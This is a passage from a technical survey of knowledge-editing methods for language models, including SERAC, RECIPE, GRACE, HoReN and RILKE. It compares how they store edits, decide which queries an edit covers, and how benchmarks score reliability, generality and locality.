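Mitchell and colleagues compared SERAC with other editors on four tasks, usually with ten edits at once. The harder questions include entailed questions and near misses. "Classifier and base model" is a version of SERAC without the small model. It puts the retrieved edit before the query and lets the base model answer. Each cell gives edit success, then drawdown.

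| Task | Untrained cache | MEND | Classifier and base model | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zsRE questions | 0.944 / 0.051 | 0.823 / 0.187 | 0.487 / 0.030 | 0.986 / 0.009 |
| Harder zsRE questions | 0.515 / 0.132 | 0.478 / 0.255 | 0.278 / 0.027 | 0.913 / 0.028 |
| Fact-checking | 0.565 / 0.01 | 0.598 / 0.021 | 0.627 / 0.01 | 0.877 / 0.051 |
| Chatbot sentiment | – | 0.494 / 2.149 | 0.506 / 0 | 0.991 / 0 |

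The cache did well on ordinary questions, so they are a poor test of whether a trained classifier helps. SERAC's advantage was much larger on the harder questions. In fact-checking, where an edit is a new piece of evidence and the model has to judge related claims, Mitchell and colleagues describe every other method as close to random guessing.

They also trained MEND and SERAC on either one or ten edits at a time and tested them on up to 75. SERAC's performance hardly declined. MEND wrongly changed a higher percentage of the answers it should have preserved than the percentage it corrected of those it should have changed. MEND had done better with 75 edits in the 2021 test, but Mitchell and colleagues had trained it for that batch size.

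In the sentiment task, each edit was an instruction such as "Topic: bananas Sentiment: negative" rather than a question and an answer. The base model was BlenderBot-90M, a small chatbot. For training, Mitchell and colleagues collected about 16,000 topics and used a larger chatbot to generate positive and negative opinions on each one. They trained SERAC to make opinions with the requested sentiment more likely and opposite opinions less likely.

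The chatbot said that it loved bananas before the edit, but afterwards it complained that they were too sweet or claimed to be allergic to them. A similar edit changed its remarks about vaccines from mostly negative to positive, although vaccines were not among the training topics. Some of the new replies were muddled, such as one that called vaccines a good thing and then disagreed with them.

The score for this task combines sentiment with staying on topic, and a chatbot with no preference either way gets about 0.5. MEND scored 0.494, so its edits had essentially no effect on sentiment, but its drawdown shows they changed replies on other topics. Drawdown here measures how far the probabilities moved, so it can exceed 1. Mitchell and colleagues warned that a government could use such edits to make chatbots repeat propaganda, and that a trained SERAC would work on a newly released model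 with almost no setup.

### Where the errors come from

SERAC lets researchers test the scope decision and the answer separately, and Mitchell and colleagues measured the accuracy of each.

| Type of query | Classifier, questions | Small model, questions | Classifier, fact-checking | Small model, fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, easy | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.909 (all covered claims) | 0.875 (all covered claims) |
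| Covered, hard | 0.855 | 0.987 | – | – |
| Uncovered, easy | 0.996 | 0.123 | 0.993 | – |
| Uncovered, hard | 0.967 | 0.042 | 0.706 | – |

The classifier wrongly rejected 14.5% of hard covered questions, while the small model answered only 1.3% of them incorrectly. The small model answered just 4.2% of hard uncovered questions correctly, so when the classifier accepts one by mistake, the answer will almost certainly be wrong.

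The classifier performed worst on fact-checking, where it accepted 29.4% of the hard claims it should have rejected. Such claims can differ from the evidence by a single number, and Mitchell and colleagues doubted that a fixed-length vector could reliably distinguish 105,000 coronavirus deaths from 111,000. But on claims the edits covered, the small model made more mistakes than the classifier, so better scope decisions alone would not fix fact-checking.

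With a classifier of the same size, cross-attention raised edit success on the harder questions from 0.921 to 0.983 and cut drawdown in fact-checking from 0.247 to 0.074. A larger classifier made little further difference.

Similar wording also causes errors in editors that use the base model's own internal vectors to decide whether an edit covers a prompt. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". An unrelated prompt about Portsmouth with the same wording can be closer to the edited prompt than the rephrasing "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" is. Across the edited prompts tested, a similarly worded but irrelevant prompt was closer than a rephrasing in 46% of cases for T5-small and 11% for Llama-2-7b. Training a small network to rearrange the vectors reduced these figures to 6.4% and 0%, which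 supports training a classifier, as SERAC does.

Training does not always solve the problem. In *ALOE*, Li, Xu and Xu (2026) put the scope decision inside the base model by giving each edit a gate that should open only for the questions it covers. They trained the gates partly on questions about the same subject but a different fact. After up to 1,301 edits, locality was at least 0.981, but only 22% to 47% of rephrasings got the new answer. In a sample of CounterFact edits, the average gate opening was 0.860 for the edited prompts but 0.057 for rephrasings, so most of the rephrasings failed because the edit never took effect.

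### Limits of the design

SERAC needs training examples that resemble the edits it will later receive. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, trained SERAC on UniEdit, a large collection of facts from 25 fields, and used it to edit Qwen3-8B. Generality was 81.8% on UniEdit but 41.6% on CounterFact. Adding a little extra training data raised the CounterFact score to 76.0%. *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that SERAC's reliability and generality also typically rose with the number of training examples.

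Even tests with standard rephrasings can miss failures, because the rephrasings usually keep the subject's name. In *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), SERAC's generality on GPT-J was 90% for zsRE and 99% for CounterFact, but its success rate was only 18% when the question used another name for the subject.

SERAC is also limited by having a small model answer in place of a large one, especially on questions that need knowledge or reasoning beyond the edit itself. In the tests on Qwen3-8B, SERAC correctly answered 14.7% of the multi-step questions in the MQuAKE dataset, compared with 25.0% for the unedited model, probably because the classifier accepted questions that the small model couldn't answer.

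Using a separate model made sense in 2022. Without one, SERAC scored only 0.487 on ordinary questions, because its base model made poor use of the edit placed before the query. Newer models are much better at this. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) introduced LightEdit, which uses a similar classifier but lets the base model answer. With LLaMA-3-8B and 1,000 zsRE edits, adding the accepted edits to the prompt gave 90% reliability. Making the old answer less likely during generation raised this to 95%. LightEdit's classifier needed only 1,000 training examples, so a small training set can be enough when the classifier starts from a pretrained language model.

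LightEdit still needed to decide which edits applied to a question. When Jung and colleagues removed its classifier and used every retrieved edit, reliability fell by less than seven points, but locality dropped from 99.7% to 46.1%.

SERAC also retrieves only one edit per query. This reduces interference between edits, but it prevents SERAC from answering questions that depend on two of them, such as whether a new prime minister is older than a new president. LightEdit retrieves five candidates and keeps those that score at least 0.5. *DUnE* (2023) reports that SERAC became more accurate when it could place up to 16 edits in the context.

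Finally, the list of edits keeps growing. Each new edit takes up little space, but it makes the classifier more likely to accept a query by mistake and adds computation to each query, especially with cross-attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggested periodically training a copy of the base model to reproduce the whole system's answers and then emptying the list. That would put the edits into the weights and could damage other answers, a risk SERAC was designed to avoid.

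### A perfect router with nothing to gain

*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, August 2026) questioned whether standard tests measure the scope decision at all. Singh built an editor called INLAY that also keeps its edits outside a frozen base model. For each query, INLAY can recite the stored answer, reason over the retrieved text, or abstain and let the base model answer from memory. Singh ran every available action on 1,689 queries and recorded which actions gave the right answer.

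The queries came from *AKEW* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with three datasets: CounterFact, MQuAKE-CF and WikiUpdate. AKEW supplies each edit as a short statement, as a paragraph, and as a set of facts extracted from that paragraph, so Singh had nine combinations of dataset and format to test.

Singh then compared a perfect router, which always picks an action that works if there is one, with a fixed rule of reciting the stored answer where possible and otherwise reasoning over the retrieved text. Both scored 78.74% overall and tied in all nine combinations. Abstaining gave the right answer to only 19 queries, and another action also worked for each of those.

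This is because every question is about a fact that an edit has changed. The base model's old answer is wrong by design, so ignoring the edit can never improve a router's score. WikiUpdate uses real changes instead of invented ones, but its questions also ask for the updated answer.

The effect of such a test on SERAC can be estimated from the 2022 breakdown. Let $p$ be the share of queries that no edit covers, $r$ the share of covered queries that the classifier accepts, $s$ the small model's accuracy on covered queries, and $q$ the share of uncovered queries that the classifier rejects. If every wrong scope decision leads to a wrong answer, the overall score is

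$$(1-p)\,r s + p\,q,$$

while a rule that accepts every query scores $(1-p)\,s$. For the hard questions, $r = 0.855$, $s = 0.987$ and $q = 0.967$. When $p = 0$, as in Singh's test, SERAC would score 0.84 and the rule that accepts everything 0.99. When half the queries are uncovered, the scores are 0.91 and 0.49. The classifier is worth having once about 13% of the queries are uncovered.

Singh had earlier trained a router that improved accuracy by 15.9 points on two of the MQuAKE-CF combinations. The gain turned out to come from correcting INLAY's original settings, which had been blocking useful edits, and the fixed rule did just as well. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.97 had made no difference, because the system was already more than 97% confident in its wrong matches. SERAC's rule also uses only the highest score, so an overconfident classifier would cause the same problem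 in SERAC.

Singh removed the relevant edit from the store for about half the sample to create queries for which abstaining was right. The perfect router then beat the fixed rule by 4.2 percentage points, and abstaining was the only action that worked for 52 queries. The gain was small because it includes only queries that the fixed rule gets wrong and another action gets right. Sometimes the base model also lacked the right answer, or INLAY reached the right answer despite retrieving an irrelevant edit.

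Singh's conclusion that current benchmarks cannot measure the scope decision holds for the questions in this experiment but is too broad for the field as a whole. Wu and colleagues had acknowledged that AKEW did not yet test irrelevant facts, and *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) had already added such tests to AKEW's CounterFact portion. Singh's own results include scores on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, where INLAY scores 0.826 on GPT-J, well below the 0.999 of WISE, another editor that stores edits separately.

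Tests with uncovered questions can clearly separate good routers from bad ones. In *When to Write and When to Suppress*, Zhang and Huang (2026) compared several routers on 1,000 edits from each dataset. On CounterFact, a router based on general-purpose text embeddings correctly left only 49% of neighbouring questions alone, while a small trained network left 98.5% alone and matching the subject's name left 98% alone. Name matching failed completely on their version of zsRE, where the uncovered questions asked for a different fact about the same subject.

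Singh's result is therefore a good reason to distrust any score that covers only edited questions and their rephrasings, since an editor that never rejects a query can get full marks. Singh did not test SERAC, so the result is weak evidence about how accurate SERAC's classifier is. Removing an edit also creates fairly easy cases, because the closest remaining edit will often concern a different subject. Questions about other facts concerning an edited subject are harder, and INLAY handled them poorly in Singh's separate test on RippleEdits.

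## RECIPE and retrieval from a growing store of edits

RECIPE (RetriEval-augmented ContInuous Prompt lEarning) keeps its edits in a store, as SERAC does, but the base model answers every query. If a stored edit covers the query, RECIPE puts three learned vectors in front of the query's words to steer the base model towards the new answer. Chen and colleagues designed it as a lighter alternative to LTE's fine-tuned model and longer text prompts.

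### Turning an edit into three vectors

RECIPE stores an edit in four steps.

1. It joins the question and the new answer into one statement, such as "Who is the prime minister of the UK? Andy Burnham".
2. RoBERTa, a small language model that converts text into vectors, reads the statement. RECIPE pools the output vectors and passes them through a small network, which produces a key of 4,096 numbers.
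3. Another small network turns the key into three vectors, each the size of one of the base model's word vectors. These three vectors are the soft prompt.
4. RECIPE adds the key and the soft prompt to the store.

LLaMA-2 7B has word vectors of 4,096 entries, so each stored pair contains 16,384 numbers. At two bytes per number, 10,000 edits take up about 330 MB, around eleven times as much as SERAC's list. But the soft prompt depends only on the key, so RECIPE could save three quarters of this space by storing only the keys and regenerating each prompt when it is needed.

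### A threshold for each query

When a query $q$ arrives, RoBERTa and a third small network turn it into a vector $\tilde r_q$. RECIPE takes the dot product of this vector with every stored key and picks the edit $j$ with the highest score. Some edit always scores highest, even if the query is unrelated to all of them, so RECIPE also needs a way to reject that edit.

A fixed minimum score would be the simplest way, but Chen and colleagues argue that different queries need different thresholds. RECIPE therefore learns one extra key, the knowledge sentinel $r_\Theta$, which belongs to no edit. It begins as ten trainable word vectors and passes through the same networks as an edit. The best edit has to beat the sentinel:

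$$\text{prefix}(q) = \begin{cases} p_j & \text{if } \tilde r_q \cdot r_j > \tilde r_q \cdot r_\Theta,\\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $r_j$ is the key of edit $j$ and $p_j$ its soft prompt.

Suppose the store holds the Burnham edit and the edit that makes Percy Snow a goaltender. Two queries might go as follows, with invented scores.

| Query | Burnham edit | Snow edit | Sentinel | What the base model receives |
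|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the UK PM? | 5.8 | 0.9 | 4.9 | Burnham soft prompt, then the query |
| Who was the UK prime minister in 2025? | 6.3 | 1.0 | 7.0 | The query alone |

The first query gets the soft prompt, and the base model should answer "Andy Burnham". The second query scores higher than the first against the Burnham edit, but it scores higher still against the sentinel, so the base model answers "Keir Starmer", as it did before any editing. No fixed threshold could get both right, because it would have to accept 5.8 and reject 6.3.

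Rearranged, the rule is $\tilde r_q \cdot (r_j - r_\Theta) > 0$, so each edit satisfies it for every query vector on one side of a flat boundary. Adding an edit can extend the region where at least one edit satisfies the rule, but can never shrink it.

### Training the prompts and the retrieval

RECIPE trains the soft prompts and the retrieval together, with the base model's weights fixed. The editing loss for one training example is

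$$-\log p(a_e \mid p, q_e)\; -\; \log p(a_g \mid p, q_g)\; +\; \mathrm{KL}\big(f(q_l)\,\big\|\,f(p \oplus q_l)\big),$$

where $p$ is the edit's soft prompt, $q_e$ the edited question, $q_g$ a rephrasing, $q_l$ an unrelated question, $a_e$ and $a_g$ the right answers, and $\oplus$ means placing one sequence before another. The last term trains the soft prompt to leave an unrelated answer alone even when RECIPE retrieves it by mistake. SERAC's small model gets no such training.

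The retrieval loss uses a contrastive function, which is small when a query vector $q$ scores higher with the right key $k_+$ than with the other candidates in a set $R$:

$$\delta(q, k_+, R) = -\log \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_+}}{\sum_{k \in R} e^{\,q \cdot k}}.$$

Training uses batches of eight edits. RECIPE applies $\delta$ to teach three preferences:

- An edited question and its rephrasing should match their own edit ahead of the other seven edits and the sentinel.
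- An unrelated question should match the sentinel ahead of all eight edits.
- If an edit's own key is missing from the candidates, its question and rephrasing should match the sentinel ahead of the remaining seven.

Together these place the sentinel's score below the right edit's and above those of all other edits. In the first row of the table above, the right edit leads by 0.9, but $\delta$ is still 0.35, so training would keep widening the gap.

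Training is easier than the real task because the sentinel must score higher than only seven or eight irrelevant edits, while in a store of 10,000 edits it must score higher than thousands.

### From one edit to 10,000

Chen and colleagues compared RECIPE with ten other editors on LLaMA-2 7B. The table shows reliability on ZsRE, as a percentage, after different numbers of successive edits.

| Editor | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
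|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 47.9 | 44.1 | 36.0 | 14.7 | 6.6 |
| MEND | 73.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 53.5 | 41.1 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 24.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| MALMEN | 46.4 | 96.2 | 54.3 | 32.0 | 15.8 |
| WILKE | 50.7 | 46.0 | 21.5 | 15.2 | 7.4 |
| T-Patcher | 86.4 | 57.3 | 46.1 | 44.7 | 37.5 |
| GRACE | 99.2 | 52.1 | 47.6 | 42.0 | 38.5 |
| R-ROME | 51.9 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 48.7 | 45.9 |
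| LTE | 99.0 | 97.2 | 95.2 | 93.0 | 88.8 |
| RECIPE | 99.4 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 93.8 |

The unedited model averages 27.3% on edited questions across the three datasets in the study, so a score near zero means an editor has damaged the model, not just failed to change it. MEND's score is near zero by ten edits. MALMEN scores much higher with ten edits than with one, possibly because it is designed for batches, but its score then declines steadily.

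ROME and MEMIT did much better on GPT-J, where both still had a reliability above 80% after ten edits. MEND failed there too, with a reliability of 0.4%.

RECIPE lost only 5.6 points over 10,000 edits, and its design narrows down the cause. A new edit changes neither the soft prompts already in the store nor the sentinel's score. An edited question that worked at first can therefore fail later only if another edit scores higher than the right one, so that RECIPE retrieves the wrong prompt.

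R-ROME retrieves stored ROME edits. On LLaMA-2, its reliability hardly falls as the store grows, but it starts at 51.9% because ROME's individual edits often fail on that model. On GPT-J, where ROME works well, R-ROME's reliability starts at 96.8%.

The table below shows the full results after 1,000 edits. Each cell lists reliability, generality and locality, in that order. General ability is the average score on four standard tests, and the unedited model's average is 37.7.

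| Editor | ZsRE | CounterFact | RIPE | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 15 / 13 / 3 | 7 / 1 / 3 | 8 / 2 / 2 | 20.8 |
| MEND | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 19.5 |
| ROME | 2 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 19.2 |
| MEMIT | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 19.1 |
| MALMEN | 32 / 29 / 28 | 16 / 16 / 23 | 42 / 38 / 39 | 19.8 |
| WILKE | 15 / 13 / 25 | 13 / 12 / 43 | 15 / 14 / 11 | 19.2 |
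| T-Patcher | 45 / 41 / 4 | 65 / 33 / 12 | 42 / 27 / 10 | 19.2 |
| GRACE | 42 / 33 / 97 | 53 / 13 / 91 | 38 / 30 / 91 | 37.5 |
| R-ROME | 49 / 36 / 94 | 36 / 14 / 88 | 41 / 17 / 69 | 37.5 |
| LTE | 93 / 91 / 84 | 96 / 95 / 89 | 95 / 85 / 80 | 25.3 |
| RECIPE | 96 / 95 / 100 | 96 / 96 / 94 | 96 / 86 / 92 | 37.7 |

LTE comes close to RECIPE on reliability and generality but seriously damages the base model. Its score fell from 38.9% to 19.5% on CommonsenseQA and from 41.5% to 23.2% on the exam questions of MMLU, where random guessing would get about 20% and 25%. On the reasoning test ANLI, LTE scored 33.4%, but the unedited model scored only 34.0% and random guessing would get about 33%, so ANLI could not have revealed any damage.

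Most of the harm probably comes from LTE's initial fine-tuning, not from the edits. Its locality on ZsRE was already down to 85.9% after one edit and fell only to 83.4% after 10,000. Chen and colleagues retrained LTE on their own datasets and suspect that it overfit them, so a broader training set might do less harm.

RECIPE's scores also depend on its training data. Chen and colleagues trained it on examples from the same three datasets they used to test it, so the results don't show whether it would handle unfamiliar kinds of edit better than SERAC. They note that they tested mainly question answering and lacked the hardware for larger base models or an encoder larger than RoBERTa.

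### What the prompts and the sentinel contribute

Chen and colleagues also tested RECIPE with parts removed, averaging the results over the three datasets. In one test, they replaced the sentinel with a fixed threshold and trained the retrieval with an ordinary contrastive loss. After 1,000 edits, generality was 86.6% instead of 92.3%, and locality was 88.6% instead of 95.4%. The sentinel therefore helps, but RECIPE keeps most of its generality and locality with a fixed threshold.

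Replacing the soft prompt with the text of the edit had a much larger effect, lowering reliability to 27.4%. This is almost exactly the unedited model's score, which suggests that the text did not affect LLaMA-2's answers at all. That is surprising, since a fact in the prompt usually has at least some influence.

LightEdit's results show that newer models respond readily to such text. Zhang and Huang tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 CounterFact edits, counting an answer as correct if the model preferred it to the alternative. Adding the text of the edit raised the overall score from 41% to 79% without training the base model. The case for soft prompts may now depend more on their short length than on a model's inability to use plain text.

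Three prompt vectors worked best. Using only one reduced generality in particular, while using more than three slightly improved reliability and generality but somewhat reduced locality. Chen and colleagues suggest that three work well because a fact has a subject, a relation and an object. They found that sets of three lie closer to LLaMA-2's word vectors than sets of one or five, but this is weak evidence that each vector represents one part of the fact.

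### How false matches add up

Every new edit is another chance to match a query that it doesn't cover. Suppose each stored edit wrongly matches an unrelated query with probability 0.0001, an invented figure, and that these errors are independent. With $N$ edits, the probability of at least one false match is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^N.$$

| Stored edits | Unrelated queries with a false match |
|---|---|
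| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

To keep the rate at 1% with 10,000 edits, each edit could match only about one unrelated query in a million.

Some queries resemble many edits and most resemble none, so routing errors are not independent. Suppose 1% of unrelated queries each have a 0.01 chance of matching any given edit, and the other 99% never match. The average chance per edit is still 0.0001, but 10,000 edits would misroute only 1% of unrelated queries, instead of the 63% expected if errors were independent.

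RECIPE's results on CounterFact fit this picture better than the simple formula. After 100 edits, 3.5% of unrelated answers had changed. If errors were independent, about 30% would have changed after 1,000 edits, but only 6.3% did. On ZsRE, where the unrelated questions have little in common with the edits, 99.98% of unrelated answers were still unchanged after 1,000 edits.

The soft prompt's training also helps, because a false match need not change the answer. The same retrieval error could do more harm in a system that sends the query to a separate model or overwrites an internal vector.

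### Storing an edit and finding it again

Several editors keep edits outside the original weights and need no prior edit training. Their failures help distinguish storing many edits from finding the right one.

Each entry in GRACE's dictionary pairs a key with a replacement, both internal vectors from one layer. If a query's vector falls within the key's radius, GRACE substitutes the replacement. WISE copies one of the base model's MLP weight matrices and writes all edits into the copy. It trains groups of edits on different random subsets of the copy's weights and then merges them. For each query, it compares the outputs of the copy and the original, and uses the copy if they differ enough.

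*HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) compares both with its own editor on LLaMA-3.1-8B, using ZsRE edits. The table cells give reliability, generality and locality.

| Editor | 1,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.99 / 0.05 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.06 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.62 / 0.59 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.36 / 0.98 |
| UltraEdit | 0.88 / 0.86 / 0.54 | 0.86 / 0.84 / 0.42 |
| HoReN | 0.99 / 0.93 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.92 / 0.96 |

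GRACE stores 10,000 edits almost perfectly but hardly ever retrieves one when the wording changes. WISE's generality is close to its reliability, so an edit that works usually works for rephrasings too, but fewer edits work as more of them share a copy of fixed size. UltraEdit, which has no store, keeps most of its edits, but by 10,000 edits it has changed more than half of the model's output on unrelated questions.

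Scores for the same editor can differ widely between papers. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, GRACE's reliability on ZsRE was 0.99 after 2,000 edits in this comparison and 0.46 after 3,000 in another, and Chen and colleagues had measured 0.42 on LLaMA-2 after 1,000. GRACE and WISE also score differently when a model has to generate its answers freely. Because scores depend on settings and scoring methods, comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons across papers.

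HoReN keeps GRACE's dictionary but changes the search. It averages the internal vectors of the last 60% of a prompt's tokens and rescales the result to length one, so that only its direction counts. Before looking for a match, it moves the query vector $q$ slightly towards the stored keys:

$$q \leftarrow \text{normalise}\big(0.9\,q + 0.1\,q_{\text{new}}\big), \qquad q_{\text{new}} = \text{normalise}\big(\text{softmax}(20\,qK^{T})\,K\big),$$

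where the rows of $K$ are the stored keys. The softmax gives most weight to the most similar keys. A key whose cosine similarity to the query is 0.3 higher than another's gets about 400 times its weight. A rephrasing should therefore move towards the right key, while an unrelated query, about equally far from all the keys, should barely move. The idea comes from Hopfield networks, which recover a stored pattern from an imperfect version of it.

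Fang and colleagues tested these changes one at a time with 1,000 edits. GRACE's generality was 0.07 with the same token averaging. Rescaling the vectors raised it to 0.33, and adding the movement towards the keys raised it to 0.93. Reliability and locality stayed at 0.99 or above. The store held the edits in every test, so nearly all of the improvement came from better retrieval.

It is less certain how much of this gain needs a Hopfield network. If all the weight went to the right key, one Hopfield step would raise a cosine similarity of 0.82 to about 0.85, which is HoReN's threshold for this model. The test kept the threshold fixed, so a slightly lower one might have produced part of the gain without the extra step. More steps are harmful because unrelated queries also end up at stored keys, and with eight or more steps, locality fell to about 0.07.

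In the longest test, HoReN made 50,000 successive ZsRE edits. Reliability stayed above 0.99 and generality above 0.91, while locality fell gradually from 1.00 to 0.89. The softmax includes every stored key, so each new edit can slightly change how HoReN handles an old query, although Fang and colleagues say that adding entries does not move existing decision boundaries.

Locality depended less on the number of edits than on how closely the test questions resembled them. On WikiBigEdit, the questions whose answers should stay unchanged share subjects and related relations with the edits, and HoReN's locality was 0.68 after 500 edits and 0.63 after 3,000. Its locality was therefore lower after 500 edits on this test than after 50,000 edits tested with mostly unrelated questions. WikiBigEdit may be the more realistic test, because people are likely to ask about subjects that have been in the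 news, which are also the subjects most likely to need edits.

The store also takes up more space as edits are added. HoReN adds about 4 million numbers for every 1,000 edits, not counting its keys, which roughly double that. WISE's copy stays at about 59 million numbers, so HoReN becomes larger at around 14,000 to 15,000 edits if its keys are left out.

*MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) combines shared weights with a stored record of each edit. It adds a second weight matrix beside one of the base model's own, and each edit changes only 4,096 of the added matrix's 14,336 columns. It chooses the columns by which internal values the prompt activates most strongly, then applies a fixed shuffle to their positions so that edits don't all use the most important columns. MEMOIR stores each edit's list of columns. If a query's list overlaps enough with a stored one, MEMOIR switches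 on the columns for that edit. Otherwise, it turns off the added matrix.

After 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B, MEMOIR's reliability, generality and locality were 0.94, 0.85 and 1.00. After 15,000 edits they were 0.87, 0.78 and 0.98. Even two random column lists of this size would overlap by about 29%, so the edits still share limited space. When Wang and colleagues removed the matching step from the 1,000-edit test, reliability stayed at 0.94, but generality fell to 0.77 and locality to 0.68. The matrix stored the edits equally well in both versions, but without matching, MEMOIR could not limit them to the right queries.

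### Routing as a separate problem

RILKE, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs*, lets researchers measure retrieval directly. It trains a small module for each edit that shifts the model's internal vectors at a middle layer. For each query, RILKE picks the module whose stored vector has the highest cosine similarity to the query's, if that similarity exceeds 0.9. To save space, it can also group similar edits into clusters that share a module.

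With 1,000 edits in 306 clusters, RILKE sent over 93% of rephrased questions to the right module and rejected over 98% of 5,000 MMLU questions. The edits came from UnKE, a dataset with long answers to questions such as what a particular person has achieved. MMLU's exam questions look very different from those in UnKE, so rejecting them is fairly easy.

In a harder example from Liu and colleagues, a question about Bae Geu-rin's achievements in fashion has a similarity of 0.98 to its rephrasing and 0.93 to a similarly worded question about William Watson's achievements in medicine. RILKE ranks the two correctly, but both exceed its threshold of 0.9. If the store had no edit about Watson, the question about him could trigger the edit about Bae.

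On 15,000 ZsRE edits, RILKE found the right module only 51% of the time. RankRAG, a retrieval method with a second ranking step, found it 48% of the time, so the difficulty is not specific to RILKE. With clusters averaging 3.8 edits, RILKE found the right cluster 79% of the time, while RankRAG had the right edit among its top four 83% of the time. In a separate test on 3,000 ZsRE edits, RILKE's reliability on LLaMA-3.1-8B was 0.99 and its generality 0.71. An edited question matches its own stored vector exactly, so high reliability is very weak evidence of accurate retrieval.

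*REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists unstable routing among the problems that arise as edits accumulate. Its method extends WISE by checking how often each group of edits fails, deleting the worst group and retraining on the failed examples. When Fang and colleagues tested the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 1,000 ZsRE edits, its reliability was 0.59, compared with 0.49 for WISE and 0.94 for HoReN.

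Zhang and Huang's editor, RRDA, has separate trained components for applying and withholding edits. When its router accepts a query, RRDA adds the text of the edit and switches on a small set of extra weights that favour the new answer; otherwise it uses a different set that favours the original answer. On ZsRE with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for questions outside the edits' scope, the model preferred the right answer 76% of the time with only the retrieved text and 88% with both sets of weights. The unedited model scored 82%, so the weights for rejected queries do more than undo the damage from false matches.

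RRDA scores lower on CounterFact rephrasings, at 63%, probably mainly because of its router. On this dataset RRDA uses the small trained network, which handled all the edited questions and nearly all the neighbouring ones correctly, but only 86.7% of queries overall. If the three kinds of query had equal weight in that total, it recognised only about 62% of rephrasings. The router based on text embeddings recognised about 78% by the same calculation, but it made many more false matches.

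The best router also depended on the dataset. The embedding router was the most accurate on ZsRE and on the multi-step questions of MQuAKE-CF, where it made no errors. Zhang and Huang therefore used validation examples to choose a router for each dataset. A single store of mixed edits would need one router that works for all of them.

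## What counts as a successful edit

Researchers use "reliability" for several quantities because they disagree about how to check whether an edited model gives the new answer. Some count how many tokens of the new answer the model predicts correctly when given the earlier ones. Some check only whether the new answer has become more probable than the old one. Others let the model write freely, then search its text for the new answer or have a second language model grade it. These methods can give very different results. After 1,000 edits with MEND, one study measured 51.5% success by one method and 1.8% by another.

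### Four choices in every test

Yang and colleagues (2025) divided the testing of an edit into four choices, then compared the settings common in editing research with those common in ordinary question answering.

| Choice | Lenient test (editing research) | Strict test (question answering) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The question alone | A short instruction, then the question |
| How the model answers | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
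| Where the answer ends | At the length of the right answer | Where the model stops, or at a full stop or new line |
| Scoring | Share of matching tokens | A judge model marks the answer right or wrong |

Teacher forcing means feeding the model the correct earlier words of the answer instead of its own. It is a standard way to train language models. As a test, for a question $x$ and a right answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, it gives the score

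$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_{t}\, p(t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) = y_i\big].$$

In free generation, the model has to continue from its own words:

$$\hat y_i = \arg\max_{t}\, p(t \mid x, \hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_{i-1}).$$

When a model generates an answer freely, one wrong token can lead to errors in the rest of the answer, whereas teacher forcing replaces the wrong token with the correct one before the model predicts the next.

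Teacher forcing inflates only the scores of answers that are partly wrong, though. If the model's top prediction is right at every position, the model will write the same tokens without help, provided that the prompt is the same and it always picks the most probable token. If an edit with a perfect score fails in use when the model picks tokens this way, the cause must be a different prompt or the text the model writes after the answer.

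### One answer, three scores

Suppose an edit should make the model answer "Andy Burnham", and the model splits the name into the three tokens "Andy", "Burn" and "ham". The table shows how three measures might score four invented outputs.

| What the model writes freely | Tokens matched with teacher forcing | New answer more probable than "Keir Starmer"? | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andy Burnham. | 3 of 3 | Yes | Right |
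| Andy Murray. | 2 of 3 | Yes | Wrong |
| Andy Burnham is a minister under Keir Starmer, the prime minister. | 3 of 3 | Yes | Wrong |
| Keir Starmer. | 1 of 3 | No | Wrong |

In the second row, the model predicts "Andy" correctly and then predicts "Murray". The tester replaces "Murray" with "Burn", and the model completes the name with "ham". The model named the wrong person as prime minister, but it scores 67% because two of its three predicted tokens are correct. The third output scores 100% because the test ends after three tokens, before the model contradicts itself.

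The last row could come from an unedited model, yet it scores 33% because almost any language model will predict "ham" after "Andy Burn". The same effect appears in the tests by Ma and colleagues, where unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 36.8% on the edited zsRE questions. When Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) let the same model write freely in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, they found the new answer without the old one in only 2.7% of cases. In the RECIPE paper, unedited LLaMA-2 averaged 27.3% on the edited questions, so the scores published there probably include partial matches too.

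### The same edits under both tests

Yang and colleagues built a dataset called QAEdit to test editors on real corrections. It has 19,249 questions: 11,313 from TriviaQA, 4,326 from SimpleQA and 3,610 from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. For each base model, they used only the questions it had answered wrongly, and each edit supplied the right answer.

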